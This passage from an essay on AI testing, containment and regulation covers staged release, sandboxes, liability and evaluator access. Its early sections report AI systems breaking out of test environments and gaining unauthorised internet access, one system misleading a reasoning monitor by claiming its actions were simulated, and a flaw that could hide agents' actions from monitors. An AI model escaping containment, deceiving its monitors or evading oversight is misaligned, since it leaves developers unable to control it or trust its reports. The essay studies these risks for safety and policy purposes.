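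Greater ability could still outweigh an improvement of this size. Suppose willingness falls from 80 to 30 per cent, while the chance that an attempted break-out succeeds rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The total chance of a break-out then rises from 4 to 6 per cent.

Several barriers can keep that chance low if they fail for different reasons. Two independent barriers that each fail 5 per cent of the time will fail together only 0.25 per cent of the time, but if both depend on the same faulty service, they protect no better than one. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single barrier, the correct set-up of the environment. It has since added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and that reliably caught the behaviour in later checks. Another monitor, which reads a system's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted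 the system's claim that everything was simulated.

### When testing stops

A break-out also leads people to cancel tests. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It soon restarted the internal ones, and by 31 August it had also resumed outside partners' evaluations. Partners now have to seal their environments by default and check them before every evaluation. They should also have the system under test try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

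Anthropic also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some exercises were still waiting for a person to review them or for a better monitor.

OpenAI shut down its research system and the systems derived from it on 25 July. In August, it said that many of Astra's training and testing jobs would remain paused until it had moved them to stricter environments, and that safety work would move first. In September, another research system used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

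Both companies were training their most advanced systems again by October, but outsiders had not confirmed that all the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said their earlier pilot review had found several more weaknesses at OpenAI. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access at Anthropic much like that of the company's own risk assessors.

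The harm from halting tests depends on whether releases stop too. In the example, a planner who can't test a system abandons it and loses the 2.15 the test was worth. A developer that released it untested would cause an expected loss of 5, which is 7.15 worse than testing first. Pausing only the tests could therefore make the next release more dangerous, whereas pausing training gives testers time to catch up.

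Harsh reactions to an incident might also discourage companies from looking for more incidents, because a company has less reason to start an honest search if it expects a long shutdown to follow. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The Asilomar rules

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following February, scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could continue if containment matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier ones needed specially built facilities. The scientists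 advised against some experiments until better containment was available.

They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend on physical barriers alone. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment. It later relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than many had feared.

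AI testers could also match containment to hazard, and some have begun to. OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards for work with Astra and for all hacking-related work, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. But testers who want to know the most a system can do can't weaken it first, the way the biologists weakened their bacteria, and they usually remove the system's own safeguards instead.

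Choosing the right level of containment is also harder for an AI system. A biologist could make a first estimate of the risk from what was known about the organisms involved, whereas developers test a new AI system partly because they don't know what it can do. Unlike bacteria, an AI system might also look for flaws in its containment or leave instructions for later systems. The biologists could relax their rules after years without an accident because they were still working with much the same organisms. AI developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so containment that worked for earlier systems may not work for new ones.

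## What rules would move trials from public release to contained testing?

Containment rules can make a test safer, but they give developers no reason to run the test before releasing a system. A government could give them one by taxing risky releases, making developers pay for any harm afterwards, or refusing permission to release until there is enough evidence. Several economists who have compared these options for AI favour requiring some form of permission, though part of their argument fails if even a small release could harm everyone.

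### A developer who worries too little

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer and one regulator over two periods. In the first period, the developer can offer its system to everyone, to a limited group or to nobody. In the second, it decides again and can withdraw the system. A harmful system also hurts people who don't use it, and the damage grows in proportion to the number of users. The developer bears little of this damage and thinks it less likely than the rest of society does, and neither side can persuade the other.

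Releasing a system may reveal whether it is harmful. The chance of this rises with the number of users, but the first users add the most, and above some number the release is certain to reveal it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the regulator would want. If everyone uses the system, the benefit is 1 per period, and a dangerous system also does harm of 20. Society puts the probability that the system is dangerous, d, at 20 per cent. The chance of learning whether it is dangerous is twice the square root of the share of people with access, so it reaches 100 per cent when a quarter of the population has access.

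A full release is worth 1 − 4 = −3 in the first period, so the regulator would refuse it. The best choice is to give the system to about 7 per cent of people, because with more users the extra harm would outweigh the value of the extra information. This limited release has an expected net loss of 0.21 in the first period but a 53 per cent chance of revealing whether the system is safe. If it proves safe, everybody can use it in the second period, which brings the overall value of the limited release to 0.21.

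### Why a tax gets the test wrong

Suppose the regulator makes the developer pay for all the harm after it happens. If the developer also put d at 20 per cent, it would choose the same limited release as the regulator. But a developer that puts d at 4 per cent expects to pay only 0.8 for a full release that earns it 1. (In the model, it can charge users everything the system is worth to them.) So it releases the system to everyone immediately. A developer that puts d at 10 per cent would run a limited release, but with a quarter of the population instead of 7 per cent.

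The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. The first developer would then face the right cost for a limited release, but it would still put the chance of good news at 96 per cent, compared with society's estimate of 80 per cent. This makes the information look more valuable to the developer, so it would give access to about 10 per cent of people.

A surcharge could correct the remaining error, but its size would have to depend on what the developer believes. In this example, an optimistic developer that reported its beliefs honestly would owe 0.085 more for the right limited release than one that shared the regulator's fears. Every developer would therefore claim to share those fears, and the regulator couldn't tell which ones did.

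Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows either a full release or a limited one with a cap on the number of users. When the results come in, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the example, the cap would be 7 per cent. Any developer at least as optimistic as society wants at least that many users, so they all go up to the cap, however optimistic they are, and the result is the same as the planner's.

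The two-stage rule's advantage over taxes is limited, because the comparison is with taxes that charge the same amount for each user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could match the rule if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, but such a tax would in effect be a cap. The rule's outcome is also best only in the regulator's judgment, and the regulator has to know how large the harm could be and how quickly evidence would arrive.

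The model covers only limited releases, but the second stage could also use contained tests. A developer that can release without approval gains little from a test if it already thinks its system is safe. If it needs approval and the regulator accepts only a contained test, passing gives it access to the whole market. A test that revealed the truth would then be worth up to 0.96 to the developer that puts d at 4 per cent. The same test is worth 0.8 to society, nearly four times as much as the limited release, because nobody has to be exposed to the system during the test.

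### When a small release is already too dangerous

The two-stage rule works only if people can undo a limited release. If they can't, Guerreiro and colleagues drop the second stage, and the regulator permits systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. With the numbers above, the regulator would forbid any system with a d above 5 per cent.

This may be stricter than necessary. Even if the first users can't give the system up, their experience can show whether to let anyone else have it, as in Gans's model of irreversible use. If the benefits and harms from those users continue through the second period, a release to about 1.6 per cent of people would still be worth 0.10, around half as much as the best reversible release.

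The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users matters more. Under that assumption, a cap of 7 per cent prevents 93 per cent of the first-period damage. The cap would not protect people from a system that could cause a shared catastrophe with a single user, or by escaping the developer's control.

Suppose a dangerous system might cause such a catastrophe during the limited release, with harm of 10,000. The release would then do more harm than good if the chance of catastrophe were above about 1 in 9,400. Halving the number of users would halve that chance only if each user added equally to it. If one determined criminal is enough to cause the catastrophe, or if the system could escape its users' control, a smaller release might be almost as dangerous as a larger one.

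For a system that could harm everyone, the regulator should require contained tests first and allow a limited release only if they go well. A rule that applied only at release would come too late for some dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test. The rules for testing therefore have to include containment standards, and perhaps a ban on tests that nobody can contain well enough.

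### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator that sets a cap also has to decide when to raise it, but the developer usually knows more about the technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for a rule that works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or how much risk it is willing to take.

In one model, a company advances a technology step by step, through research or wider use, and nobody can undo a step. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because others bear part of the harm or because it is racing its rivals. Both learn as the technology advances, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator.

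Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive sandbox, a limit on how far the company may go, with no additional tax or subsidy below it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it were running the project with only its own evidence. It loosens the limit after good evidence and tightens it after bad evidence.

Suppose the regulator would stop if it put d above 10 per cent, while the company would stop only above 30 per cent. If the company privately learns that d is 40 per cent, it stops before the limit, as the regulator would have wanted. If the company's private estimate is 20 per cent, it continues, but only as far as the regulator would have gone on its own evidence. The company's private information can therefore improve on the regulator's own choice but can't make the outcome worse.

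The rule is robust in that it gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might learn and however much risk it likes, provided the company is no more cautious than the regulator. It may not give the best result on average, because a company that has privately established that its technology is safe still has to stop at the limit until the regulator sees enough evidence to move the limit.

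Without a limit, the worst case is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each step without a disaster gives a company just enough added confidence to keep going, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo think technologies with rare but extreme risks naturally produce this pattern. A fixed-rate tax raises the confidence the company needs before each step, but the company can still reach that level after a long enough run without a disaster.

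Small differences in attitude to risk can then have large effects. In one example, people's income grows exponentially with a safe technology and shrinks exponentially with a dangerous one. The regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a scale economists commonly use. If the company's risk aversion is 1.6, the worst-case loss levels off as the technology advances, but if it is 1.4, the loss grows without limit.

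A subsidy below the limit is also a mistake, because it pays the company to continue when it has privately received bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a review by the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who found that financial regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the products in their sandboxes. She connects this support to the spread of harmful products, such as predatory loans.

Drug trials already work much like the adaptive limit. A company gives a new drug to a small group of people, then to larger groups, and the regulator can stop the trials if the results are bad. Medical researchers know how to compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that evidence about AI is harder to interpret, and that regulators may have to pay for it instead of waiting for it.

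The limit should apply to whatever creates the danger. For an AI system, that might be the number of users, permission to act without supervision, or publication of the weights. Well-contained tests expose nobody else, so a developer should be free to run as many as it likes. If even the first public use might cause a shared catastrophe, the limit on public use could start at zero while those tests continue.

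### What liability can't reach

Liability spares the regulator from having to predict the harm. It works best when the company knows far more about the risks than the regulator does, and when courts can trace the damage to whoever caused it. Guerreiro and colleagues think the United States, which relies heavily on lawsuits and existing consumer law, has in effect assumed that these conditions hold.

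But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a system with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $0.1 billion. If a $0.5 billion test would remove the danger, its expected benefit to society would be twenty times its cost, but the company would lose money by running it. Awarding ten times the damages wouldn't change this, because the company would go bankrupt either way.

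Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of products that act partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. For ordinary accidents, they find that making companies pay more than the actual harm can help by discouraging them from giving a product too much autonomy. But extreme risks could cause more harm than anyone could pay for in full. For these risks, they find that no liability rule is fully efficient when companies can do research aimed specifically at reducing them, and that regulation that limits the risks directly can do better.

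An upfront tax has the same weakness if the developer can't pay it. In the earlier example, the regulator's tax was 4 per period for a full release that earned the developer only 1. If the tax can take no more than the developer earns, a limited release costs the developer nothing, and it will give at least a quarter of the population access to be sure of learning the truth. The two-stage rule still works because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

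Compulsory insurance could make more money available for victims, and insurers might demand tests before covering a release. But Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that large insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. And no insurer could compensate people for a shared catastrophe.

Liability remains useful for smaller harms and can operate alongside a limit. The adaptive limit works for any company that is no more cautious than the regulator, so lawsuits that made companies more careful below the limit wouldn't undermine it. But a company's promise to pay would not justify dropping the limit.

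A developer may also be able to pass its liability to someone else. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, says in a model bill for US states that frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that build on their systems, although those businesses have little ability to test those systems. The bill would treat the systems as products and their developers as manufacturers.

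### How a weak standard can make AI less safe

Regulators face a similar choice about which company to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. First the developer and then the specialist can pay to make the system safer. A safer product earns more, and the two companies share the revenue.

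In a simple case from the paper, two companies split the revenue from a product equally. The revenue equals the product's level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell only products with a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 even without help, so it does no safety work and its profit rises to 0.2. The specialist does all the safety work itself, but only as much as the law requires, and is left with a profit of 0.04. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

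| Standard | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard that applies only to the specialist can't reduce safety if it is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached anyway. But a regulator may not know that level, and a higher standard can take away all of the specialist's profit, as in the third row.

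Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid the problem and even leave both better off. Without regulation, the two might want to promise each other more safety work, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part. The standards prevent this by making the promises binding.

The model measures safety with a single number and assumes that customers pay more for safety. The assumption about customers is least likely to hold for dangers that fall on outsiders. Still, the result is a good reason to regulate frontier developers as well as the hospitals, banks and software companies that use their systems. Those businesses also can't run many of the tests that a developer can run on its own system.

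### Regulatory sandboxes in law

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on real people under supervision, usually with some of the normal rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed one for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 jurisdictions had followed by 2020. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that companies in the British sandbox raised 15 per cent more capital. That suggests the sandbox helped the companies, but it doesn't show whether the trials protected customers.

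The sandboxes in the EU's AI Act do more to reward companies for producing evidence than to exempt them from rules that protect people. Article 57 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, required member states to set up AI sandboxes by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan and the supervising authority's guidance in good faith escapes fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop the trial if the company can't reduce a serious risk. Afterwards, the company gets a report that can speed up the assessment a high-risk system needs before it goes on sale.

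Article 60 allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for no more than six months at first. People must generally consent to take part, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The two-stage rule depends on a similar condition.

Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's approach as similar to their own proposal. It is less similar for frontier systems, because joining a sandbox is voluntary and the Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw such a model later if it finds a serious risk. So the EU has something like the rule's second stage but not its first, and withdrawal may come too late if the developer has already published the weights.

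American proposals lean more towards exemptions. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to explain how they would reduce risks, which offers some protection, but they would get the waiver before producing any evidence. Federal law didn't require approval for frontier releases, so the bill couldn't offer developers faster approval in return for better tests.

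Two states have their own versions. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office offer a company reduced fines, or time to correct a violation, under an agreement that limits the number and type of users. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets companies test systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences if they submit quarterly reports. Utah's limit on users is closer to what the economists recommend. Reports are useful only if officials can stop a trial when a report reveals a problem.

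Waiving a rule can be worthwhile if the rule prevents a company from learning something safely. For instance, a rule against giving medical advice without a licence might block a small trial in which doctors check every answer. Suspending rules on security or accident reporting would make no sense, because those rules make a trial safe and informative.

### Project Glasswing

A developer can also stage its own release. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview system from the public and gave it to roughly 50 partners through Project Glasswing. The company believed the system was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more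 than 10,000 serious flaws by June and that it was adding about 150 organisations.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of their model's limited release, in which a developer gives a system to a few users to learn about its risks. But Anthropic says Glasswing is meant to secure the world's most important software. The partners use the system to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them.

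A staged release can therefore help in a way the model leaves out. In the model, society waits to find out whether the system is dangerous, whereas in Glasswing it could use the time to make the same system less harmful. Suppose a system would do harm of 20 if criminals got it today, but only 8 once companies had repaired the flaws it could find. With d at 20 per cent, the expected harm falls from 4 to 1.6, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. This works for dangers that people can prepare for, but much less well for a system that might deliberately evade its developer's control.

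Glasswing didn't need an exemption from any protective rule, and it probably produced better evidence about the system's abilities than a small laboratory test could have. But no law required it. Anthropic chose the partners, decided when to add more, and could have ended the programme early if a rival had released a similar system. Organisations outside the programme also had to rely on others to find and repair flaws in the software they used.

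| Arrangement | What the company gets | What it needs before wider use | Who can stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rule | Permission for a limited release | Good results and approval | The regulator |
| EU sandbox | No fines under the Act if it follows the plan | The usual assessment, if the system is high-risk | A national authority |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waivers from federal rules | No general approval for frontier systems | Federal officials can end the waiver |
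| Project Glasswing | Use by selected partners | Its own decision | Anthropic |

### Do gates protect the companies already inside?

An approval process can favour large companies. A $20 million process would take 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent from one that earns $50 million. Large companies can also spend more on influencing the regulator, and may persuade it to demand the tests they already run. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they can't measure how serious they are because their model has only one developer.

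The adaptive limit is a partial answer, because a small company pays no extra tax while it stays below the limit. A start-up that makes a harmless product might never need approval. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is, and a small company with a system that could cause a catastrophe should have to pass the same tests as a large one. Public funding for the tests could reduce the disadvantage for small companies without lowering the standard.

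Fewer competitors might also mean less racing, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but this shouldn't reassure a regulator much. A single developer can still release a system too soon, and if only two or three companies remain, the regulator may depend on them for expertise.

### When the regulator is wrong

The two-stage rule replaces the developer's judgement with the regulator's, and the regulator's might be worse. Suppose in the earlier example the regulator puts d at 20 per cent when the evidence supports only 2 per cent. A full release would have been worth 1.58 over the two periods, but the regulator allows only the limited release, which is worth 0.57. In nearly half of such cases, the limited release reveals nothing and the regulator keeps a probably safe system off the market.

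If the regulator makes the opposite mistake, it permits a full release worth −2.2 instead of a limited one worth 0.21. In this example, excessive confidence therefore loses about 2.4 in value, compared with about 1.0 for excessive caution. The gap grows with the possible harm, but it would shrink or even reverse if the system's benefits were much larger, for instance if it could cure a common disease.

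Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that regulators will choose the right limits, and they note that critics think drug regulators are too strict and AI regulators too lax. A limit that changes with the evidence at least lets a regulator correct its mistakes. In the first example, it could let the developer repeat an uninformative trial.

Moving the limit is risky because a long run of releases without incident can make regulators overconfident, just as it can companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee assumes that the regulator interprets its own evidence correctly. A regulator should therefore require evidence about the specific danger before raising the limit, rather than rely on the passage of time.

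*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that change with the evidence as the default for new technologies, but it treats extreme risks separately. For those, it advises regulators to specify the disaster they are worried about and work through scenarios to imagine it before it happens. This seems right for a shared catastrophe, because regulators would have no chance to apply what they learned from it.

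The same paper warns that companies may get around a rule. If a regulator counted only users, for example, a developer could give one large customer thousands of automated copies of a system. If it counted only public releases, the developer could use the system more heavily inside the company. The limit would have to cover both automated copies and internal use.

### Trials that move abroad

A gate in one country might also send trials to another. In the earlier example, ten companies each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, and the chance that at least one would do so was 65 per cent. If six of them are in a country that introduces a gate, and the gate reduces their chance of error to 1 per cent each, the overall chance falls to 38 per cent.

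If three of the six move abroad and carry on as before, the total rises to 54 per cent, which is still better than having no gate. But if all six move, and weaker oversight there raises their chance of error to 15 per cent, the total rises to 75 per cent, leaving everyone less safe than with no gate, including the people it was meant to protect.

A country can make moving abroad less attractive to developers by applying its rules to every system sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does. This protects Europeans quite well from a system that harms only its users or the people they deal with, but not from a shared catastrophe, because a system that nobody in Europe has bought could still cause one.

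Guerreiro and colleagues therefore consider international cooperation essential when the harm crosses borders. Countries would need to agree on which systems require a contained test and to refuse approval to a developer that had skipped it elsewhere, though their laws wouldn't need to be identical. They could also accept each other's results, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat a hazardous test in every country. While only a few countries have companies that can build frontier systems, an agreement among those countries would achieve much of this.

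## Who should pay for safety evidence, and who should produce it?

Approval rules can make a developer run the tests a regulator has thought to ask for. They do less to encourage new test methods or the patient study of a failure the developer has already repaired. Someone has to pay for that work, which raises the problem of the four manufacturers again.

Suppose ten developers build similar systems, and a contained test costing 3 would show whether a common training method is dangerous. The answer is worth 1 to each developer and a combined 10 to everyone else, for a total benefit of 20. But no developer would pay for the test alone, and each would rather one of the others did. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would persuade one of them to run it. A subsidy is the right remedy here, though not for hazardous releases, because little damage from a well-contained test spills over to others.

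Paying for a safety test may not be enough to persuade a developer to run it, because the result could stop the product's release. If a developer expects to earn 5 from a release and the test has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it, the test reduces expected revenue by 0.5, on top of the cost of running it. A developer that bears little of the harm might refuse even a free test, so public funding for tests works best alongside a rule that requires them.

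Customers would use the evidence too. Askell and colleagues point out that the market rewards a company for safety only if buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, and buyers of a complex AI system usually can't. Published test results would help those buyers, but not people harmed by a system they didn't buy.

Askell and colleagues also list conditions that help rivals cooperate, including trust and a small loss for anyone whose partners fail to cooperate. Joint testing keeps that loss small. A developer that paid its tenth of the cost of the test above and got nothing in return would lose 0.3, while one that delayed a release on its own could lose its market.

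### Information per unit of hazard

A funder should base payment on how much information it gets per unit of hazard, and never pay for release itself. Hazard here means the expected harm to people outside the trial. The table gives invented values for three ways of learning about the same system.

| Way of gathering evidence | Value of the information | Expected harm to outsiders | Information per unit of hazard |
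|---|---|---|---|
| Test in a sealed environment | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Monitored use by a few staff | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Public release | 10 | 5 | 2 |

People learn the most from the public release, but they learn by far the least per unit of expected harm. If society accepted an expected harm of 1 a year to get safety evidence, it could run five monitored trials worth 20 in total, provided that each answered a different question. A single release would cause five times that much expected harm.

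A funder who looks only at the ratio can be misled, because a test that yields almost no information still has a very good ratio when its hazard is close to zero. In the earlier example of leaky containment, the sealed test was worth 0.25, while the realistic one was worth 1.65 even after subtracting the expected harm from a break-out. So the funder should also ask whether the result could change a decision, and whether the information is worth more than the hazard and the cost combined.

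Funders can unintentionally reward developers for releasing a system. A grant that requires a finished public product does this. A bonus for passing a safety test does too, because the developer can look for an easy test. Funders should therefore pay the same amount for running a test whether the system passes or fails. If they add a bounty for failures found in containment, it should go to outside testers, because a developer that earned money for every flaw could leave in a few that are easy to find.

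### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies economists' standard method for pricing reductions in the risk of death to AI. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

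A large risk justifies large spending only if the spending works. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If s is the share of income they should spend on reducing it, then

s / (1 − s) = η × R × v

Here R is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which R falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. Jones starts with deliberately low figures of η = 0.01, R = 1 per cent and v = 180. The right-hand side is then 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

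The full model allows for diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving a total risk of 0.75 per cent. Even though the baseline assumes that people care only about their own lives, it implies that they should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk in each of the ten years.

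| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 0.1% | 0 | 0.10% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
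| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better methods can reduce the amount worth spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline, because a smaller sum removes most of that risk.

Jones acknowledges that the inputs are very uncertain, and ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The justified spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs, no spending was justified, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

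The model also shows why nobody spends such sums voluntarily. Spending is worthwhile, roughly, when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. A payer who counted only a tenth of the benefit would get 0.3 and spend nothing, as would someone facing a risk of 0.1 per cent. Most companies and most countries are in that payer's position.

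Jones's least supported number is the effectiveness of spending, since nobody has evidence of how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk. He also assumes that money spent on safety can never raise the risk, which is true only if funders avoid paying for hazardous trials. His figures therefore support a large budget for whatever reduces the risk, but they don't show that evaluations should get most of it. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify".

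Spending on outside evaluation is tiny. In late 2026, six people from METR were working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, was sending six to OpenAI for four months. If each person cost $1 million a year including computing (a guess, and probably a generous one), a full year of the first team and four months of the second would cost $8 million. Jones's $100 billion is 12,500 times that. Developers' own tests and public institutes add a great deal to the spending on evaluation, but even if the two teams were only a thousandth of it, the total would be $8 billion.

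Nobody could usefully spend $100 billion on evaluations next year. At $1 million per evaluator, it would employ 100,000 people, and probably far fewer have the skills. New money might first go toward training more evaluators.

### Who should run the tests?

Developers know their systems best and can test them from the first day of training. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running system because its own staff were using it. But a developer decides what to test and how thoroughly, and it loses revenue if it finds a serious problem.

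An auditor paid by the developer has less reason than the developer to protect the product, but may want to keep the client. Suppose future fees from the developer are worth 10 to the auditor, and a critical report would end the relationship. If the auditor keeps quiet about a danger, there is a 10 per cent chance that the truth comes out and the auditor loses 50 from the damage to its reputation. By keeping quiet, it keeps the 10 in fees and takes on an expected loss of only 5. If a public body assigned and paid the auditors, their fees would no longer depend on what they reported, and the expected loss of 5 would be enough reason to report the danger.

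A public institute such as AISI doesn't need a developer's fees and can run tests whose benefits go mostly to other people. But an institute without legal powers needs the developer's cooperation to see a system before release, and its budget depends on politicians who may also want a thriving AI industry. Public testers also have accidents, as AISI did in its runs with live internet access.

The case for public funding is stronger than the case for having one public body produce all the evidence, because several producers using different methods are less likely to miss the same danger. A government could raise the money with a levy on developers, and Jones asks whether a tax on the chips used for AI should fund safety research. A chip tax would also make large training runs slightly more expensive, whereas a subsidy from general taxation would not.

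### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026 the main developers have been trying a fourth arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". The companies have since kept their promises to different degrees.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of that information would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets independent evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

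METR has nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it can't see customer data or the design of the models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, work on a narrow question and need approval to publish.

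The right to complain about a redaction matters because outsiders can infer little from a missing report alone. Suppose one review in five finds a serious problem, the company blocks half of those reports, and ordinary confidentiality holds back 30 per cent of the harmless ones. When a report is missing, the chance of a serious problem is then 29 per cent, not much more than the 20 per cent an outsider would have assumed anyway. If the evaluator can say that the company removed evidence behind a finding about risk, outsiders can interpret the missing report much more easily.

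OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether OpenAI's systems try to undermine the company's control over them, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within it.

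Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Under the Apollo terms he quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

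The limits on conversations between assessors and staff may matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches Apollo's assessors without OpenAI's pre-approval, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Staff often know about a problem before it appears in any test record. One OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

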